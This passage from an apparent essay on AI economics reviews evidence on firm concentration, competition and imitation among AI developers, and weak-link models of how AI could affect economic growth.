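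Records of firm growth fit this picture, though they can't show that managers are the cause. In the 1930s the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Later studies of American manufacturers found that larger and older firms tended to grow more slowly. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda examined a much broader set of American employers and found that small firms grow faster mainly because many of them are young. Among firms of the same age, growth had no systematic relationship with size. Many young firms closed, but those that survived grew quickly.

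On average, large firms do not grow faster in percentage terms than small ones, so being large does not usually speed up growth. But averages reveal little about a handful of exceptional firms. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues studied such companies in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using American census data from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' combined share of sales rose from 38% to 43% in a typical manufacturing industry, and from 15% to 30% in retail. Autor and colleagues argue that technology and wider competition made it easier for customers to switch to the most productive firms. Concentration rose most in industries where technology was advancing quickly.

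This is good evidence that the best firms can gain more from their lead than they used to. But the gains took thirty years, and in manufacturing they were modest. The figures also count whichever four firms were largest in a given year, so a rising share doesn't mean the same firms stayed in front.

### Networks that grow and unravel

Network effects are perhaps the best reason to expect one firm to dominate its market permanently, but they weaken as a network grows. A social network becomes more useful to each member as more people join, which attracts others. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, but most people want to reach only a few hundred others. Once those people have joined, another million strangers add little to the network's usefulness.

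A newcomer can challenge a larger social network by winning over one small group at a time. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and spread from one university to the next while MySpace was much larger. Facebook overtook MySpace in the United States in 2009. The feedback that had helped MySpace grow then worked against it, since each person who left gave their friends less reason to stay. News Corp bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

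Facebook has lasted much longer and now has more than three billion users. It has lasted partly because its parent company, Meta, bought two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. TikTok still gained more than a billion users without rebuilding their networks of friends, because it mostly recommends videos by strangers. In November 2025 an American judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, in large part because people also spent time on TikTok and YouTube.

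### Why some leads lasted

Leading chip makers and MySpace lost ground when a new product made much of their advantage obsolete. Better methods can have the same effect. *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) shows that data and algorithms complement each other when a firm has little of either, but can substitute for each other once it has plenty of one. A company with a huge stock of data can therefore lose to a rival with better algorithms.

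Google has kept about 90% of the world's searches for well over a decade. Much of what it learned stayed useful, because people went on typing queries and clicking on links. Google was also better than its rivals. In the study by Klein and colleagues, even people who didn't know which search engine they were judging rated its results highest.

Habit strengthened Google's position. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept it afterwards. Many said it was better than they had expected. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones, which keeps most people from comparing the two. The researchers estimate that Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24% if people were attentive, knew how good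 both products were and could switch without effort. They also estimate that giving Bing Google's data would barely change that share.

A lead is most likely to last when the firm's accumulated advantage remains useful in new products and customers seldom try anything else. Neither condition requires the leader to improve at an increasing rate. Google would keep its share even if its results improved slowly, as long as no rival overtook it or users did not notice when one did. A firm with 90% of a market cannot double its share, so further growth has to come from a larger market or from new products.

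## Competition, imitation and concentration among AI developers

Being ahead could help an AI developer more than it helps a search engine or an aircraft maker, because the developer's product can help build its own successor. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this an "intelligence feedback loop". A company with better internal models than its rivals makes faster progress on the next model. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the company could pull further ahead until it dominates the market.

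Rivals learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and trying to reproduce what its products do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies build on the transformer, which Google researchers developed. Rivals can also distil a leader's model by training their own on its answers. Copying is usually cheaper than discovery because the imitator doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments.

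### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

A simple model shows which effect wins. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's technology divided by its closest rival's. If they are level, x is 0, and if the leader is twice as advanced, x is 0.69. Suppose that

dx/dt = (b − s)x

The rate at which a lead x adds to itself is b, and the rate at which imitation reduces it is s. The lead grows only if b exceeds s. If b is 0.5 a year and s is 0.8, both invented values, the lead halves in ln 2/0.3, or about 2.3 years. A company that began twice as advanced as its rival is then only about 1.4 times as advanced. If the two values were swapped, the lead would double in the same time and the company would be four times as advanced. In either case both companies may be improving rapidly, because x measures only the gap between them.

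Jones's research equation suggests what b might be. Suppose that both companies have fully automated their research and own the same number of chips. The growth rate of each company's technology is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and for a small lead

b ≈ (λ − β)g

where g is the current growth rate in logarithms. If technology improves tenfold a year, g is 2.3, and a gap of 0.2 between λ and β makes b about 0.46. If β is larger than λ, b is negative. The lead then shrinks even if nobody copies anything, because the leader is working on harder problems. A lead in software therefore feeds itself only if r is above 1, which is also the condition for a software-only loop to accelerate.

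Some advantages, such as a richer parent company, do not depend on the size of the lead. If they add a fixed amount c to x each year, and s is larger than b, x settles at c/(s − b). With c at 0.15 and the earlier values of b and s, x settles at 0.5, which makes the leader about 1.6 times as advanced as its rival. If b rose to 0.7, x would settle at 1.5, making the leader about 4.5 times as advanced. A company can therefore stay ahead for years without running away, but its lead becomes very sensitive to b as b approaches s.

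### How quickly rivals catch up

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other language model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The top models were so close that users preferred the first-ranked model to the fourth only 58% of the time.

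Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, come closest to measuring s − b. They examined 47 occasions between March 2024 and October 2026 when a release sharply improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain fell from 0.51 standard deviations of model capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. This implies that s − b is about 0.74 a year, so a lead halves in about 11 months. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval for the halving time of six months to four years.

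Still, developers that were ahead tended to stay ahead overall. Across the 22 developers in the data, current position predicted position six months later almost one for one. The lead model can explain both findings if some developers have a lasting advantage, c. The boost from any one release fades, but a developer with more money or better staff returns to its usual place near the front.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly an ability spreads beyond the company that first developed it. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the gap between the best model and the best open one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026. The best models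 were improving by about one standard deviation a year, so the lag fell from about nine months to between four and five.

Epoch AI likewise puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. But the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the shorter estimates probably overstate the speed of imitation.

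*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap between Chinese models and their competitors to as much as nine months. However, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones. With so many imitators, most can fail and a leader's methods will still spread if one succeeds and publishes its model.

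### Lower prices and customers who switch

Imitation also reduces what a leader can earn from a discovery. Korinek and Vipra describe the market of 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving another customer. If a discovery halves that cost and competition then halves the price, customers receive the gain, and the company has no extra money for its next discovery unless the lower price greatly increases sales.

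*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% price cut raises usage by only slightly more than 1% in the short run, so revenue barely changes. The estimate comes from price differences between companies that host the same model. Over several years, however, customers could find many more uses for cheap AI.

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues found that matching the best models of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimate that prices fell 71% a year between 2024 and 2026, after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. But *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds no clear fall in prices for the most advanced models, because models that reason step by step cost about 31 times as much as those that don't. A leader can charge a premium for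 the best model only until a rival offers something similar for less.

Leading AI models usually lose much of their market share within months. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from rivals, and between a tenth and a third went to newer models from the same company, depending on the method.

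MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* seems to contradict this. It describes a study of the same marketplace by Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, who found that new models rarely take customers from other developers. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, customers moved to it from Sonnet 3.5, while usage of rival models hardly changed. But this study tracked existing usage soon after a release, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured shares over a year in which the market grew twelvefold. The typical leading model that was still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. Rivals gained share mainly by capturing new demand, and missing out on that demand matters to a company whose research costs keep rising.

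Which company leads depends on the measure. Anthropic, Google and xAI each processed the most text on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. But Anthropic led in revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with a third to two thirds of the market. It kept that lead by replacing its models often, and its top releases typically came one week after a rival's.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so these figures probably overstate competition in the wider market. Demirer and colleagues also examined companies that use Microsoft's cloud service. About half used a single model in any month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability but accounted for less than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheap open models can hold prices down even if few customers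 use them, because customers could switch to them. It adds that switching may become harder as an AI service accumulates a customer's history and connects to more of its software.

### Why a few companies could still dominate

Korinek and Vipra list several forces that could concentrate the market. The most obvious is the rising cost of developing a leading model. Suppose customers provide $60 billion a year for research and profit, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market then has room for at most six leading developers. If the cost triples and the market doesn't grow, there is room for only two. If both triple, there is still room for six.

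So far, revenue has grown faster than research spending at the two developers with the best public data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. Spending on computing power for research roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2025, to $8.3 billion, and rose 2.7-fold at Anthropic, to $4.1 billion. This makes it easier for established developers to keep competing, but a newcomer would need billions of dollars before earning anything.

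Newcomers also have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for scarce chips and staff. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay them more to move. Google designs its own chips, owns a cloud business and can train on data from YouTube. Such advantages raise c in the lead model.

Spending has not determined the ranking of the leading companies, however. OpenAI spent about twice as much as Anthropic on computing power for research in 2025, yet Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter. AI models also lack the strong network effects of a social network, since ChatGPT is hardly more useful to one person when a friend joins. Korinek and Vipra think that user data matter somewhat but are not the main source of better models. The intelligence feedback loop is therefore the best remaining reason to expect one company to pull far ahead.

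Late in the period Zhang and colleagues studied, the Herfindahl index for revenue on OpenRouter, which is the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.35. A market split equally among about three companies would have a similar index. The market is concentrated, but no single company has taken it over.

### How sharing can speed up the whole field

Copying narrows a lead by helping the followers, and it need not slow the leader. It could even make the whole field accelerate when no company would do so alone. Burtsev shows how by extending his reproduction number to several developers.

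In a hypothetical example with two companies, an improvement worth one unit at either company leads to another 0.7 units there in the next round. If the companies share nothing, the gains shrink each round and total about 3.3 units, including the first. If each improvement also leads to 0.4 units at the other company, each round produces 1.1 times as much as the one before, so the gains grow.

For more companies, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue, which gives the factor by which gains eventually multiply in each round. With two companies that each have an internal value of 0.7, the factor is

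0.7 + √(uv)

where u is the effect of the first company on the second and v is the effect of the second on the first. If the follower copies a great deal (u = 0.8) but the leader learns nothing in return (v = 0), the factor stays at 0.7. It is 0.98 if v is 0.1 and 1.1 if v is 0.2. Imitation that only goes one way helps the follower catch up without creating a joint loop. For the field to amplify its own progress, the leader has to learn something from the followers too, as large developers did when they adopted Muon from the NanoGPT contest.

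Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI development. The table shows how long the first developer in each takes to reach the two levels of capability he labels artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

| | Research effort | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open field with strong sharing | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
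| Global competition with slow, uneven sharing | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In Burtsev's simulations, the open field reaches superintelligence first, although its developers put in the least effort and none of them could sustain the amplification alone. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much one AI company's progress speeds up another's. The simulations leave out prices, and a company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries and undercut it may invest less in making them. The open scenario allows for only a 20% reduction in effort.

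### When rivals cannot copy the leader

Imitation depends on access to other developers' methods. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most AI companies published their methods fairly freely, but competition has since made them more secretive, which lowers s. If every company keeps its methods secret, each also loses what it would have learned from the others, so one developer's lead may last longer while the field as a whole slows down.

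Keeping a strong model for internal use is a more effective barrier, because rivals must be able to query a model to distil it. Suppose rivals need four months to match a model after its release, and technology improves tenfold a year. A leader that releases its models immediately is about 2.2 times as advanced as its rivals. If it uses each model privately for six months before release, rivals are really ten months behind and the leader is 6.8 times as advanced, though public comparisons would still show a four-month lag.

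Withholding a model is expensive, however, because the company gives up sales of its best product while its older ones lose customers to rivals' new releases. Withholding makes most sense for a company that has patient investors and whose models greatly speed up its own research.

Willison quotes a critic who proposes the reverse: the company with the best model should let everyone else use it for AI research but not do so itself. In the lead model, this would lower b and raise s. The critic adds that the frontier would then stop advancing, but a rival could still advance it by using the leader's model to build a better one.

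Mergers would remove some of the imitators. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important role in the takeovers of the smaller developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. A merger could also reduce the pressure to improve. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equal companies for which each release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue. Each company released four new models a year when they competed and three when they maximised their joint profit.

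If progress accelerated, a lead could start to widen despite imitation, even with no change in secrecy or the number of rivals. In the approximation b ≈ (λ − β)g, b rises with the growth rate. If λ exceeds β by 0.2 and s stays at 0.8, a lead shrinks as long as technology improves less than about 55-fold a year and widens if it improves faster. This assumes that imitation doesn't speed up too, but automated researchers could help followers work out how a leader's product was made, which would raise s. However, hiring the leader's staff would teach a rival less if most of the expertise was in the leader's models.

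Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could limit the intelligence feedback loop by making companies share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the best tools, though they attach safety caveats to such sharing. In Burtsev's model, the policy that stops one company from running away could also push the whole field past the threshold for self-amplification.

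## Slow sectors and the growth of the whole economy

Faster AI research may not speed up growth in total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that the computers on people's desks are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Jones thinks AI could eventually raise that rate, but he expects this to take decades because people still do most of the work that limits output.

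### How a fast-growing sector shrinks

When an industry becomes more productive, competition lowers its prices. Customers then buy more of its product, but perhaps not enough to keep their spending on it from falling. This again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how far people shift their purchases towards a product that gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, the product's share of spending shrinks as its price falls.

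Suppose an economy spends half its income on computing and half on care for children and the elderly. Productivity grows by 20% a year in computing and 1% a year in care, and σ is 0.5. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of these two rates, weighted by spending.

| Year | Computing's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 6% |
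| 20 | 15% | 4% |
| 40 | 3% | 1.5% |

The economy slows because a growing share of its spending goes to care, even though neither sector has slowed down. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If σ were above 1, computing's share would rise instead and growth would approach 20%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as evidence that σ is well below 1, but the decline is fairly small. If computing became, say, 100 times cheaper over that period, the decline alone would imply a σ of about 0.9. A much lower σ fits only if computers were also taking over new tasks, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, which would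 have kept their share from falling further.

### The weak-link model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had become brittle in the cold. The disaster partly inspired Kremer, who also wrote the model of population and technology, to develop a theory of production in which one failed part can ruin the whole product. Jones and Tonetti apply a milder version of this idea to the economy. Output, Y, depends on many tasks, each done in some quantity Y_i and with some weight α_i:

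Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the same kind of function that describes how researchers and experiments combine inside an AI company. A σ below 1 again means that no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another.

Now suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

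(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinite software would raise output by only about 2%. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Share of output perfected | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (work done at a computer) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
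| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They count half of all wages, or a third of output, as pay for work that a remote employee could do on a computer. With these values, perfecting all of that work would make the economy just under a fifth richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar gain, 19%, from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive labour accounts for half of the economy's inputs. The table gives 19% for that share if σ is 0.2.

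These gains are one-off increases in the level of output. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19% would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and growth would then return to its old rate. The calculation covers only the tasks that software does today. It leaves out the benefits from tasks that unlimited software would surely take over from people, and from other work that programmers could move to.

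By the same mathematics, a failure in one task can reduce output far more than an equal improvement would raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. If tasks worth 1% of output become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become ten times less productive, output at first falls by 68%. A σ of 0.2 reproduces that figure, whereas 0.3 would give a fall of 39%. In practice, firms would limit the loss by moving workers to the damaged task or finding a way round it. Jones still concludes that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while making harm from it, such as an attack on the financial system, arrive sooner.

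### How much past growth came from automation

In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. At the moment a firm switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because a task that improved slowly while people did it now improves at the pace of machines.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional workers and capital. Its growth rate is

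baseline growth + s_K × (growth of machines' productivity − growth of people's)

where s_K is the share of income that goes to capital. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and s_K averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was −0.1% and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. People, in other words, hardly got better at the tasks they kept. The economists ask how much better a graduate today would be at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950, and answer that the difference is probably small.

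Official statistics supply most of these numbers, but no agency records how many tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, such as attaching tyres in a car factory, and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, private business had automated about a third of its tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

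The economists then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but that machines had kept improving at the ones they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper doesn't estimate the lost growth in that case, but the minimum loss under its formula would be only a few percent. The choice of σ matters less. The loss is at least 57% of growth if σ is 0.1, and more than all of it if σ is 0.5.

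The estimates also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines had an advantage of at least five percentage points a year in every industry they studied, but by March they had lowered this to three. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The broad finding that growth depends on extending machines to new tasks seems more reliable than the 87% figure.

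### Slow growth, or an explosion around 2060

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti model a feedback loop in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. They assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole economy, so r is only a third.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

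This faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. Because its growth rates for the first years were too high, its dates are more useful for estimating how long such an acceleration would take than for predicting when it would happen.

The economists summarise each loop in a number that works like the feedback exponent, p. It is about 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. With p at 0.95 and a population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at

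0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year

If p were 0.90, it would settle at 9%, and if p were above 1, it would never settle. The cautious simulation is therefore just below the threshold for an explosion, and it looks cautious because a loop that close to the threshold takes a very long time to speed up.

An approximation in the paper shows what determines p:

p ≈ (g_L + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here g_L is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the current growth of output. Jones and Tonetti set g_L at 0.5% and g at 3%. If σ is 0.3 and x is 1.7%, p is about 1. Lowering σ to 0.2 reduces p only to about 0.9, but raising x to 4% instead doubles it to about 2. The speed of automation therefore matters more than the exact strength of the weak links.

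Jones and Tonetti also compare three cases: machines eventually do every task, they eventually do all but a vanishing share, or they can never do the last 3%. In the third case, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow simulation, however, all three cases look the same for about 75 years, so several decades of rising growth would not show whether growth would later explode or fall almost to zero.

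Growth in the fast case is higher in later versions, reaching 13% by 2040 in Jones's slides from May 2026 instead of almost 10%, while the slow case barely changes. The paper came out again on 23 November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, with the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. In the published version of his essay, Jones expects that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He finished the essay before Anthropic approached him, and he has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026.

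### Whether the past is a good guide

The case for a low σ rests mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis of many such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and individual papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms in these studies could also change which tasks they automated, which makes replacement look easier than it is with a fixed division of tasks, so the true σ should be lower than the estimates.

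But the estimates come from economies in which people still did many of the tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, too, growth explodes if machines can do every task, because a richer economy can then build more of whatever it lacks. The table above shows that σ matters most when machines can do almost every task. Perfecting 95% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and by 20 if it is 0.5. No historical data come from an economy that automated.

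The two sides disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some of them, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

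This is a fair objection to extrapolating a steady 1.7% a year. The post's positive case is weaker because it relies on rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, which are mostly about software, and assumes that physical work will follow. It also predicts new weak links after 2030, such as energy, so even on this view scarcity would move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

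Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions how the model treats innovation. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks at once. In reality, directed technical change would steer inventors towards the tasks that hold back the whole economy. Coey adds that AI could make research itself more productive, or could help people do the bottleneck tasks better without replacing them. These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in the slow simulation. But inventors have always had an incentive to relieve bottlenecks, and the historical data already include the results. To speed up growth this way, AI would have to make inventors much better at relieving bottlenecks than they were before.

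Jones and Tonetti's strongest evidence is how little earlier inventions changed growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with machines such as the spinning jenny. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all came after 1870, and none of them moved American growth away from 2% for long. Jones suggests growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI might merely keep it at 2% for a while longer.

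Earlier technologies also took a long time to spread. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in American industry until about 1920. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years and then 0.38% for another 20. Jones gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005, though people still do most of the driving more than twenty years later.

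### What rapid growth would require

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei's figure of 10–15% a year and a prediction by an Anthropic researcher that the economy could double every year in the 2030s.

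They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice the American norm. One that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6% a year, and after another 15 years it is 100 times its original size. People who find 15% growth plausible might hesitate to predict that the average person will be ten times as rich by 2041.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth if machines replace workers throughout the economy. They argue that this could happen soon only if five conditions all hold. Automation has to be fast and reach every industry. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. Someone has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. And AI has to make technology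 advance explosively.

The shrinking share of computing calls the condition about spending into question. If AI makes films, software and legal advice almost free, people may spend the savings on homes in good locations or on services they want from a person. Those purchases would then make up most of the economy, and their slow growth would determine how fast the whole economy grows. Land is an especially difficult weak link to fix because research cannot create more of it in the centre of a city, although better transport or taller buildings can partly make up for that.

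Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how soon it would arrive explained much less of the difference.

### Narrow and broad abilities

An AI system with narrow abilities, such as writing code for chips or running training experiments, can be extremely useful to AI researchers but of limited use to everyone else. Broader abilities, such as handling unfamiliar objects, managing a building site or calming an angry customer, matter in much more of the economy.

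Suppose that AI perfects a set of coding tasks that account for 60% of the cost of AI research but only 2% of national output, and that σ is 0.5 in both cases. AI research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, while national output makes a one-time gain of about 2%. The 60% is invented, but the example shows how the AI loop could accelerate for years with little effect on national output.

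Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this case. It has a single stock of ideas, and research uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so weak links hold back AI research as much as they hold back kindergartens and building sites. Coey points out that a model of recursive self-improvement would have to separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The slow simulation is therefore weak evidence against a software-only loop, which depends on fewer kinds of work than the whole economy does.

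Narrow progress could spread in two ways. Better AI researchers might discover how to build systems with broad abilities, including robots, and in some economists' models automation spreads quickly enough to cause explosive growth across the whole economy. AI companies also need broad abilities to fund their expansion. A model that is excellent at improving AI but can do little for hospitals or shops brings in limited revenue, which makes it harder to finance more computing power. A company that automates a third of the economy's work would have far more to spend on chips, even if total output rose by only a fifth.

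### What national figures show so far

AI has not yet visibly raised national economic growth. Liang (2026), in the Chinese essay *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who Would Like to Experience Mass Unemployment?"), reports that China's economy grew 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025. Forecasters expected slightly less than 5% for 2026. Liang sees no clear change in American growth either, despite the rise in share prices.

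These figures are a weak test, because nobody knows how fast either economy would have grown without AI. The effect may also be too small to see. A standard rule, Hulten's theorem, estimates the gain in national productivity by multiplying the share of the economy affected by the average cost saving. If AI has made tasks worth 2% of output 30% cheaper over three years, productivity has risen by 0.6% in total, or 0.2% a year, which is smaller than the ordinary changes in growth from year to year.

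The economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule in 2024 to estimate that AI would raise productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's figure would be hard to detect in national statistics, but the larger one would add more than half to America's usual productivity growth and should become visible within several years. Both estimates predate AI agents that can work for hours without help, so the share of tasks affected is probably larger now than the share used in either.

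Computers offer a precedent for a long delay. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their contribution did not show up clearly until the mid-1990s. Some benefits of AI may never appear in those statistics. If AI research led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients would gain years of healthy life, but measured output would mainly reflect what they paid for the drug.

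## How linked feedback loops can overcome the limits

The limits on self-improvement look strongest when everything else stays fixed. Software research runs short of chips if nobody builds more of them, and both software and chip research run short of money if the economy grows slowly. But AI could loosen these limits all at once. Better software would help engineers design chips, better chips would run more automated researchers and experiments, and higher economic output would pay for both. Davidson and colleagues work out when these linked loops make growth super-exponential, or "explosive", even if each loop is too weak to do so alone.

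### Two technologies that help each other

Suppose that a fixed number of people work on software and another fixed number on chips. Ideas get harder to find in both fields, at rates βS and βH, so progress in either would slow down on its own. Let φS be the percentage by which 1% better chips speed up software research, and φH the percentage by which 1% better software speeds up chip research. Growth explodes if

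φS × φH > βS × βH

As an invented example, suppose φS is 0.6, φH is 0.8, βS is 1 and βH is 0.4. If chips get 1% better, software research speeds up by 0.6%, and software can become 0.6% better before its growth falls back to the old rate. The better software speeds up chip research by 0.48%. Because ideas for chips run out more slowly than ideas for software, chips can become 0.48/0.4, or 1.2%, better before their growth falls back too. The initial 1% improvement has led to a further 1.2%, and the next round brings a larger gain. If φH were only 0.6, the further gain would be 0.9% and growth would slow.

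### Software, chips and the wider economy

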